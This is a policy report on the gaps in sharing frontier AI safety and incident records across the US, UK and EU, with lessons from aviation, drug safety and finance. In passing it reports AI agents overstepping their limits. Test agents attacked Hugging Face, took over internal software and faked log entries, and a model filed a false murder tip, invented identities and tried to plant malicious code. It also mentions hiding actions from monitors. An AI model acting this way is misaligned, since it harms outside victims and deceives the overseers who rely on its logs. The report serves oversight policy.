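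There is a security case for some secrecy, and Londoño accepts part of it. In December OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the companies told the US government without delay and consulted it about what to publish and when. They are withholding their methods and the timing of new findings. Publishing a detailed test of a model's ability to find such weaknesses could help an attacker repeat the work.

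Taylor replies that cryptographers settled the same worry long ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them partly because anyone can examine them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows it, while published test questions lose value once developers can train on the answers. Taylor's proposal mostly avoids this problem, since he wants CAISSI to publish one tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. The government could keep the hacking tasks secret and still publish the names of participating companies, the kinds of ability it tests and what happens when a model fails, none of which seems useful to an attacker.

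### The October practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The practices grew out of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response plans (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*). CISA says the guidance is particularly relevant to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not yet released the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was running them with reduced safeguards.

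The document defines two kinds of event, which The National Law Review summarises:

- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to limit the task or ensure human oversight.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

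An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident, and one event can be both. A control incident may also not involve hacking, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine in a way its operator did not allow.

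These definitions are much wider than the state laws' "critical safety incident", because they include events that hurt nobody and stay inside the company. They would probably have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software, discovered on 5 July. The unauthorised internet access in late May would arguably count too, at least as a near miss. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, CAISSI and the NSA could have heard about the problem about six weeks before the attack.

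The false murder tip in Philadelphia is less clear. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so the case depends on whether an implicit policy barred it from accusing strangers of murder. Most people would say that one did, but a company's lawyers might disagree.

Excluding attackers' instructions is difficult in practice. If an attacker uses hidden text on a web page to make an agent break into a server, the break-in does not count primarily as a control incident, although the server's owner suffers the same damage. Responders often can't tell which kind of event occurred until they have read the logs, so a company that waited to find out could delay its report by days.

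The advice on evidence would have helped with several problems in the Hugging Face investigation. Under that advice, developers should preserve the model's weights, saved versions from training, the test environment, network logs and the actions that a safeguard blocked. They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned. Such logs would have left less doubt about OpenAI's transcripts, in which its agents had faked some entries.

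The practices also call for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. METR and Redwood Research had relied on one of the attacking models to read most of the transcripts. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that saving prompts and outputs for investigators can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them, MeriTalk reports.

After an incident, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including organisations that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. It should file any legally required reports, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. These reports should explain the unsanctioned actions, because a list of damaged systems would not show why the agent took them. The last practice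 is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The co-founder of the security firm Mitiga complains in TechRadar that the document addresses only organisations that train, test or deploy agents, although most victims of the summer's incidents were doing none of these. He also notes that the monitoring advice omits the login tokens and permissions that agents use to act on other companies' systems. Records of their use are valuable because the agent does not write them. The criticism is fair, although the advice on notifying victims and sharing transcripts would give victims far more information than most received in 2026.

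Officials may not be able to compare the reports. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans further guidance on reporting but has set no deadlines.

### The task force's demand

On 9 October, a week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they were obliged to report. Its statement, a response to the visa applications, called for immediate disclosure and remedies as a matter of national security. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Aydogan reports that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

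| | October practices | Task force's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| Events | Control incidents and near misses | Incidents involving a company's models |
| Recipient | CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Federal officials, through a process still in development |
| Timing | After any reports that the law requires | Immediately |

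Clayton's later remarks suggest the obligation was more a warning than a rule. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he was still describing a reporting process to be developed, and the task force was considering mandatory requirements. In the meantime, a company that wanted to comply had to decide for itself what counted as an incident. It still had a good reason to report, because it depended on the government's goodwill when it released its next model.

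The task force assigned Michael to build the process, which is supposed to provide early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, a wider range than the October practices cover. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Press accounts of that meeting do not mention a deadline, a reporting form or a list of reportable events.

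The same meeting discussed protecting companies from legal consequences, but reports disagree about which companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's account also concerns potential victims, specifically operators of critical infrastructure.

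The difference matters because victims and developers hold different records. Protection for a hospital might encourage it to share its server logs, but would not give the developer any new reason to hand over the agent's instructions and reasoning. An older protection was also in doubt, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which supports the exchange of information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026.

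### What the UK gets by agreement

The UK has no direct equivalent of the American task force's demand. Its main source of technical information is UK AISI, which tests models that developers agree to share. Hersey (2025) reports in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with the British and American institutes in 2025, although no regulation required it. The arrangement dates back to 2023, when leading labs pledged to provide early access.

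Testing by agreement can produce findings that a company's incident report might never contain. In a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, UK AISI found that the model invented false identities, contacted real people and tried to insert malicious code into a widely used open-source project. The institute called it the most serious documented case of AI deception, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Because UK AISI ran the test itself, it did not have to wait for the developer to find the behaviour and decide whether to disclose it.

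UK AISI also publishes some of its tools, including the testing software Inspect. Outsiders can use Inspect to run their own tests, but it does not give them the institute's confidential results or its access to unreleased models.

UK AISI relies on developers' agreement, so it can't force them to hand over a model, extend a test or open their activity logs. For example, it could not insist on more than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also has no right to be told about incidents in tests it did not run. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a British company in July, the victim could have reported the break-in to the police, but no AI law would have required OpenAI to explain the attack to UK AISI.

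A British AI bill could change this, but it does not appear to be close. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a compact that would cover disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact could eventually cover more developers than a national law, but until countries agree to it, UK AISI's access depends on the companies.

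### Facts that no single body receives

No American or British body routinely receives both the victim's and the developer's records of an attack by an AI agent. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had the record of the intrusion and OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning. Under the October practices, OpenAI's account would go to CAISSI and the NSA. CISA or the police might have the victim's account, but someone would still have to recognise that the two accounts were of the same event. According to Taylor, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing in July, five days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it.

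Officials also lack the session counts and detection rates needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of control incidents. Anthropic published the number of test runs it had reviewed, but the published summaries of the October practices include no request for such a total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may know that a company has installed 40,000 chips in Malaysia, and CAISI may have tested one of that company's models, but no federal rule in force connects the chips to the model. UK AISI has no right to either record. A developer could therefore train a second, more capable model on the same chips and keep it for internal use without any of the three bodies having a record of it.

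Both governments also depend on companies to volunteer information about how much such internal models speed up the development of their successors. Even METR could measure this at Anthropic only by invitation. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

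## Why do holders of safety information not share it?

Officials lack some safety records because no law requires anyone to share them. In other cases, the holder has a reason, or even a legal duty, to keep a record private. These barriers protect different things and apply to different people, so a reform that removes one may leave the others.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For an AI developer, this can include training methods, a model's design and the techniques that get the model to perform best in a test. The law protects the owner against people who take or leak the secret, but it doesn't stop the owner from sharing it. A developer that doesn't share its own trade secrets is therefore usually choosing not to, which can be reasonable because publishing a secret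 ends its protection.

A secret shared in confidence can remain protected. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show it unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the act. Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and forbid copying or note-taking. A developer that removes secrets from a published document must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. By contrast, METR's report on four companies noted only the redactions that METR considered highly relevant.

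The act entitles Illinois officials to only the redacted version of the audit report, although another clause provides for the possibility that they will obtain the full version. Unless they obtain it, a private auditor will know more about a developer's compliance than the state that enforces the law.

### Findings that would help attackers

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak or an unfixed software flaw. Withholding them protects the public as well as the developer, who usually decides what to withhold. Researchers can usually publish ordinary software flaws once a fix is available. Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely because a method that works on one model often works on others. That is a good reason to tell rival developers privately before telling the public.

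Sharing information with officials also gives thieves more places to steal it from. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had not yet decided which EU bodies would get access, and its spokesman gave no specifics about how they would keep the model safe, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

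Officials often don't need the dangerous details. To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, they need to know that a jailbreak exists, how often it works and which versions it affects, but usually not its exact wording.

### Competition law and the Frontier Model Forum

Competition law, which protects customers from rivals that coordinate instead of competing, restricts what developers tell one another and what cloud providers tell one another. It doesn't normally stop a company from reporting to a regulator. A developer can tell a rival about a jailbreak with little legal risk, but sharing when its next model will come out and how many chips it has reserved to run it could help both companies time their releases or set prices. It is less clear whether two developers could legally agree to delay their models until they had fixed a shared flaw, because the agreement would improve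 safety but also keep two products off the market.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about digital threats for security purposes. But Congress did not write the law with misbehaving AI agents in mind, and it was close to expiring in December 2026.

The best evidence that rival developers can share safety information lawfully is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they share must fall into one of three categories:

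- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or autonomous action.

The companies may use the information for nine purposes related to safety or security, including evaluating models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and planning for incidents. The forum says it designed the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

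According to the brief, the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The brief gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, how quickly they did so or what they changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute had complained in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. Six competitors probably wouldn't maintain the arrangement if they got nothing from it, but outsiders cannot check whether it has prevented any harm.

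The agreement also leaves out many organisations that might need a warning. Hugging Face is not a participant, so even a prompt alert to the group in July would not have reached the company under attack. xAI is not a participant either, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing, but none of the agreement's three categories covers compute-use records. The forum wants to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

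### Should sharing trigger a report?

The forum argues in its brief that taking part in an exchange like this must not create a duty to report to a regulator, because otherwise companies "will rationally limit what they share". It also considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other early warnings, partly because they spare officials from handling many minor reports.

If companies discuss near misses only among themselves, the public might never hear about them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that most policy definitions of an incident, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, require actual harm. When the law doesn't cover an event and companies keep it private, smaller developers, insurers and potential victims learn nothing from it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its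 working definition of an incident. The uses it lists for incident information include finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

A law could address the forum's concern and keep public oversight if it said that telling another company about an event creates no new duty to report, but left in place any duty that arises from the event itself. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer would have to report the break-in whether or not it had also warned Google. Companies would then lose nothing by sharing, but they could not use the forum as a substitute for reporting. Near misses would still need either their own legal reporting requirement or a voluntary channel to officials, such as the one that NIST, the NSA and CISA set up in October.

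### Candid reports in court

A useful incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that such a report could be just as useful to "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor". Liability law is meant to protect people a company has harmed, but it also gives the company a reason to write less down. A company that is attacked has the same reason if its own poor security exposed customers' data.

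OpenAI's experience will not encourage other developers to be open. Its published account of the early warnings gave some support to California's later lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But silence would have protected OpenAI only partly, because the attorney general could have subpoenaed the same facts. Silence protects a company most when outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about, which is also when the public most needs a report.

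The state reporting laws give developers little protection in court. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or a victim's lawyer can't get one from the agency through a records request. A court could still order the developer to produce its own records. The duties in the Illinois act "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Private individuals can't sue a developer just for breaking the act, but they can still sue over any damage they suffer.

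### Personal data and classified information

Activity logs contain what people typed, which may include medical problems, passwords or details about someone else. Privacy law limits how anyone holding personal data can share it, including an attacked company whose server logs identify its customers. The EU's data protection regulation allows disclosures that another law requires, but only of the personal data needed for the purpose.

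Privacy concerns are often easy to address. Officials need the number of sessions to turn a count of incidents into a rate, and that number contains no personal data. Transcripts of internal tests usually contain little personal data, because the agents work on artificial tasks without real users. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a developer's own records of an event like the Hugging Face attack, provided somebody first removes any data the agents took from the victim.

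Classification is much harder to overcome. It protects national security, and officials, contractors and anyone else with access to the material can go to prison for disclosing it. A developer can't waive it, and only the government can declassify a record or give more people security clearances. For example, a state official without a clearance could not examine the classified hacking benchmark behind the federal government's early-access framework.

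### Secrecy between public bodies

A public body that receives a record may not be free to share it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. The state AI laws add their own restrictions, which differ between incident reports and the summaries of internal risks that large developers must submit. The table uses Counsel Stack's copy of California's law, the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

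| | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May officials pass on incident reports? | Yes, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Yes, to other governmental entities | Yes, to the same recipients as in California |
| May they pass on summaries of risks from internal use? | The law gives no express permission | Yes, to other governmental entities | The law gives no express permission |
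| Who may see those summaries inside the agency? | Staff with "a specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" | Staff with "a specific need to know" |

Suppose a summary showed that an unreleased model had begun hiding its actions from monitors, but no event had met the definition of a critical safety incident. New York could send the summary to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Californian officials could argue that a federal expert has a specific need to know. But a cautious agency there would probably not share the summary, because the legislature expressly allowed it to share incident reports and employees' complaints and did not mention summaries.

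Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. Extra care with these summaries may be justified, since they could describe a company's most valuable unreleased work. But New York's law also tells officials to limit access, and it still lets them share the summaries. Other states could copy its wording. Until they do, New York may be the best way to get this information to the federal government, since mostly the same developers will have to send New York mostly the same summaries.

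If a developer chose to follow an approved federal standard instead of New York's reporting rules, it would still have to send the state copies of its incident reports when it filed them federally. California's reporting section and the Illinois act don't require copies, so those states could stop receiving incident reports if they accepted a federal standard.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that the article looks balanced but in practice favours companies' secrecy over oversight. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission investigates developers, only partly supports this argument.

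The Commission itself has broad access to the models it evaluates. It can demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and it can make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Most of the restrictions are on sharing the information afterwards. In formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission generally may not disclose documents that contain business secrets. The independent experts it appoints have the same duty of confidentiality and must also obey Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which requires EU officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave their posts.

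A company facing a fine from the Commission can normally have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's documents without redactions, including those from other companies. These people can't be employees of the company or show it the documents. If a cloud provider had supplied records about a developer, for example, the developer's outside experts could check them without revealing the provider's secrets to the developer. Two rivals could use a similar arrangement to compare safety evidence.

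Under Article 78(5), as Arnold and Llerena describe it, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have confidentiality agreements with them. It is unclear whether any such agreement exists for frontier AI. The AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute have agreed to exchange information and test models together, according to EU Reporter, but a general agreement like this does not necessarily allow officials to hand over a company's confidential files. Countries outside the EU are making their own arrangements. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, commits the two countries' institutes to share information on what frontier models can do.

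Without such agreements, each government has to ask the companies separately. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how they had changed their safety practices. California's attorney general was also seeking details of OpenAI's incidents. If OpenAI gave the two authorities different figures, perhaps because they defined an incident differently, the authorities might not notice.

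### The incentive not to look

A company can also avoid an awkward disclosure by never creating a record of the problem. Suppose that AI agents break their limits 100 times a year at each of two companies, A and B. A reviews most of its logs and finds 60 cases. B makes a few spot checks and finds five. Both companies must report the cases they find, and both fix the causes.

| | Company A | Company B |
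|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases found and reported | 60 | 5 |
| Cases whose cause remains unfixed | 40 | 95 |

To a reader of the reports, A looks twelve times as dangerous as B, although it has fixed far more of its problems.

B may even save money by not looking. Say that each report costs a company $500,000 in legal work and lost business. Each case it misses has a 1% chance of leading to an accident that costs the company $20 million and other people $180 million. The average cost of missing a case is then:

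- for the company: 1% × $20 million = $200,000
- for everyone, including the company: 1% × $200 million = $2 million

B saves $300,000 each time it misses a case, plus what it saves on monitoring, while society as a whole loses far more. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever reporting a fault costs a company more than it expects to lose by missing it.

Companies sometimes share safety information voluntarily. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins and announced the three it found, though no law required it to do either. Engineers want to fix their products, and a reputation for honesty has some value. But a company under financial pressure may care less about either, and officials most need to hear from companies in that position.

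Arnold and Llerena are concerned that a reporting duty can reward a company for testing less. One remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing. If two similar companies had to search their logs equally thoroughly, they would report about the same number of cases. Companies should also have to state how much they checked, so that a low count from a few spot checks doesn't look like a good record.

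Ensuring that the tests are good is difficult, since B could formally comply by buying a weak monitoring tool. The Illinois audits will help only partly. Auditors will check whether a developer follows the act and its own safety framework, but the act mostly lists topics that the framework must cover and does not say how much testing is enough. Developers also face fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow their frameworks and up to $3 million for later ones, which gives them a reason to promise little.

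Another remedy is to make reporting cheaper. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them "good faith" credits with regulators, when they disclose near misses. If these measures cut the cost of a report in the example from $500,000 to $100,000, B would save money by finding its faults, as long as searching for them cost less than $100,000 per case.

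Near misses are a good place to start offering this protection because they usually have no victims who would lose a claim. Extending it to incidents that caused harm would be riskier, since a reckless company could release a dangerous product and then escape the consequences by reporting the harm. A sensible limit would be to reduce official penalties for prompt and complete reports but leave victims free to sue, although the risk of lawsuits would still give developers some reason to withhold information.

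Legal protection doesn't prevent bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it. In the example, the public would learn that the two companies had found 65 cases in total. A would no longer look worse than B, but readers couldn't tell that B had barely looked. Anonymity is also difficult with so few frontier developers. If a report mentioned 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know that the company was OpenAI.

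Officials need each company's own figures, including how much it checked, even if they publish only totals. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require anonymised yearly reports. California's first is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. None of the three laws requires the report to state how much the developers checked.

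## How have other industries joined records held by many parties?

Officials in aviation, medicine and finance have already had to combine records from organisations that had good reasons to keep them private. American aviation collects reports and flight data centrally and removes the names. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves medical records where they are and sends its questions to the insurers and hospitals that hold them. Financial regulators make firms report their contracts under common codes.

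### Aviation reports: a recipient that cannot punish

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as "shared within company only". In December, a TWA jet hit a mountain on the same approach, and all 92 people aboard died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the next year. It soon decided that people would report more if another agency received the reports, so it chose NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

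A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong on a form with a detachable strip for their name. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days, group it with any others about the same event, and may call the author with questions. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy and destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts choose for detailed study go into a public database without names.

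The strip also gives pilots a reason to report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use the report as evidence. If it learns of the mistake another way, the pilot can produce the strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This applies only if the mistake was accidental, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents are not protected, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

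By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. But NASA cannot require airports to make such changes. Its report counts are also a poor measure of danger, because people choose what to report.

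The easiest part of NASA's system to copy for AI is a recipient that cannot fine those who send it information. The federal centre that tests frontier models has no power to fine developers. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, so developers may not see it as neutral in the way that pilots see NASA.

The reward is harder to copy because the FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement, while their employers fear lawsuits. A regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not remove any of these fears.

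A protected reporting channel would also have to exist alongside ordinary enforcement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine industries and found that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people report less to an agency that may punish them. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and none of them excuses anyone from reports the law requires.

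### Pooled flight data and the Washington collision

ASRS depends on people noticing a problem and reporting it. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines added Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which also uses data from the aircraft. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, combines flight-recorder data and pilots' reports with radar tracks, weather and other records. According to ASIAS's *About*, each airline still owns its data, which no other member can look at directly and nobody may use for punishment. An airline can compare itself with the group average but not with a named competitor.

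ASIAS began with four airlines and fifteen years later had 46, which covered more than 99% of US airline operations, McCollum writes in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. One of its studies examined cockpit warnings about high ground that pilots thought were false. An airline looking only at its own data might have blamed a few faulty alarms, but the pooled data let analysts work out why the alarms went off when the aircraft were in no danger. McCollum was writing for MITRE's own website, which probably explains why the article describes only successes.

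The best-documented failure came on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, set out the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Several systems had recorded signs of the danger for years.

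| Source | What it showed near the airport | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports in ASIAS | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | The FAA and the airline did not identify a heightened risk |
| Collision alarms in aircraft, picked up by receivers on the ground | About 15 a month | ASIAS could get the data but did not actively monitor them |
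| ARIA, the FAA's automatic risk detector | Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 390 times a month | FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule |
| PDARS, an FAA radar archive | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of aeroplanes, 5.6 times a month | The FAA had not used it to count close encounters |
| The Army's own safety system | No near misses | The Army was not a member of ASIAS |

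The figures range from fewer than two reports a month to 390 encounters because "too close" had no standard definition. ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA staff classified none as a near collision. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data, notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that even the estimates made after the accident conflicted at first.

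Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. Controllers at the airport knew about the risk and had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013, but more senior FAA officials did not adopt the idea. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should link different kinds of AI data with one another and with specific measures to reduce the risk. The Washington case is strong evidence for linking data to such measures.

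Aviation reporting is much more complete for events that are easy to recognise, such as collisions with wildlife. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. The October 2026 definition of a control incident refers to "significant" actions and implicit policies, so applying it is more like judging whether something was "too close" than recognising a bird strike.

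Frontier AI meets few of the other conditions that helped ASIAS. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a safety incident at one airline is often directly relevant to others. Developers build different models, although some problems, such as jailbreaks, carry over from one model to another. Removing names also protects an airline better than it would protect an AI company. In a pool of two developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exact figure. A pool of six would be safer, but a distinctive event would still reveal which developer it came from.

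A voluntary pool lacks records from parties that don't join, as the Army's absence from ASIAS shows. ASIAS covered almost every airline flight but had no flight data from the helicopters involved in some of the close calls. Similarly, the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement cannot contribute xAI's or DeepSeek's records.

### Medicine: the query travels, the records stay

After a 2007 law required a drug-safety system covering at least 100 million people, the FDA launched Sentinel, which now collects new data on about 138.7 million. Insurers and health-care organisations keep the patient records behind their own firewalls rather than in a central store, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. They all arrange the records in the same format, so a program written once can run on all of them.

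The FDA used Sentinel to examine drugs such as Wegovy, which belong to a group called GLP-1 drugs and treat obesity or diabetes. In July 2023, after reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking them, the agency began to investigate. The Sentinel part of the inquiry followed four steps:

1. The FDA designed a study comparing new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of another kind of diabetes drug, SGLT2 inhibitors. The outcome was intentional self-harm.
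2. Sentinel's operations centre turned the design into code and sent it to 10 data partners.
3. Each partner ran the code on its own records and returned results without names, typically as summaries.
4. The centre combined the results and gave them to the FDA.

The study covered 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes, according to the FDA (2026). After adjustment for differences between the groups, there were 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years (equivalent to 1,000 people followed for one year) with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with the comparison drugs. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports a hazard ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), which compares the risk in the two groups over time. The drugs might reduce the risk a little or make no difference, but an increase of more than about 8% is unlikely.

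In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from three weight-loss drugs. Sentinel alone could not have settled whether the drugs increased this risk. Its main comparison covered people with diabetes, while the warning was on drugs for obesity, and the outcome was self-harm, not suicidal thoughts. For patients who had obesity without diabetes, Sentinel produced only a descriptive analysis. The FDA also relied on 91 clinical trials with 107,910 patients, which found no increased risk.

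In this case too, the concern came from ordinary side-effect reports rather than from Sentinel. Sentinel was more useful for counting the people who had taken the drug without harm, a number those reports lacked.

Running the same code everywhere doesn't make up for a weak study design. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare dabigatran, a new blood thinner, with warfarin, an older one, and saw no sign of more bleeding with dabigatran. That analysis did not adjust for important differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients, which did adjust for them, found that patients on dabigatran had serious bleeding in the stomach and intestines more often than those on warfarin, but had fewer strokes and deaths.

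In a similar query for AI, every developer might report how many agent sessions it ran last month and in how many of them an agent entered an outside system without permission. Developers have enough sessions, but they would first have to agree on what a session is, whereas insurers could start from diagnosis codes that doctors had used for decades to bill for treatment.

Time is a bigger difficulty. The GLP-1 study used records from October 2015 to September 2023, and the whole inquiry took two and a half years. That is acceptable for a drug whose molecule stays the same, but AI models change faster. OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had released a successor by November. A query about AI would need an answer in days or weeks. It would also need to record the exact version of the model and its safeguards so that the total didn't mix different products.

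The most important point may be that the data partners have no stake in the result. An insurer loses little if a drug turns out to be dangerous, because another company makes it. A developer that answered the query above would be counting the faults of its own product, and could lower the count by searching less carefully. Businesses that buy models from several developers are more like the insurers, but they can't see the developers' internal tests.

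### Finance: a code for every firm and trade

A swap is a private contract in which two firms agree to exchange payments. In one common type, the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt. Before the 2008 crisis, no regulator had a complete list of these contracts. When Lehman Brothers collapsed and the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, officials could not quickly work out which other firms would lose money, or how much.

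In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that firms should report swaps to central databases called trade repositories. The United States required this by law in 2010, and reporting began at the end of 2012. Several repositories competed for the business, and firms filled in the same fields differently. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the main American swaps regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files, referring to a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank more than $6 billion.

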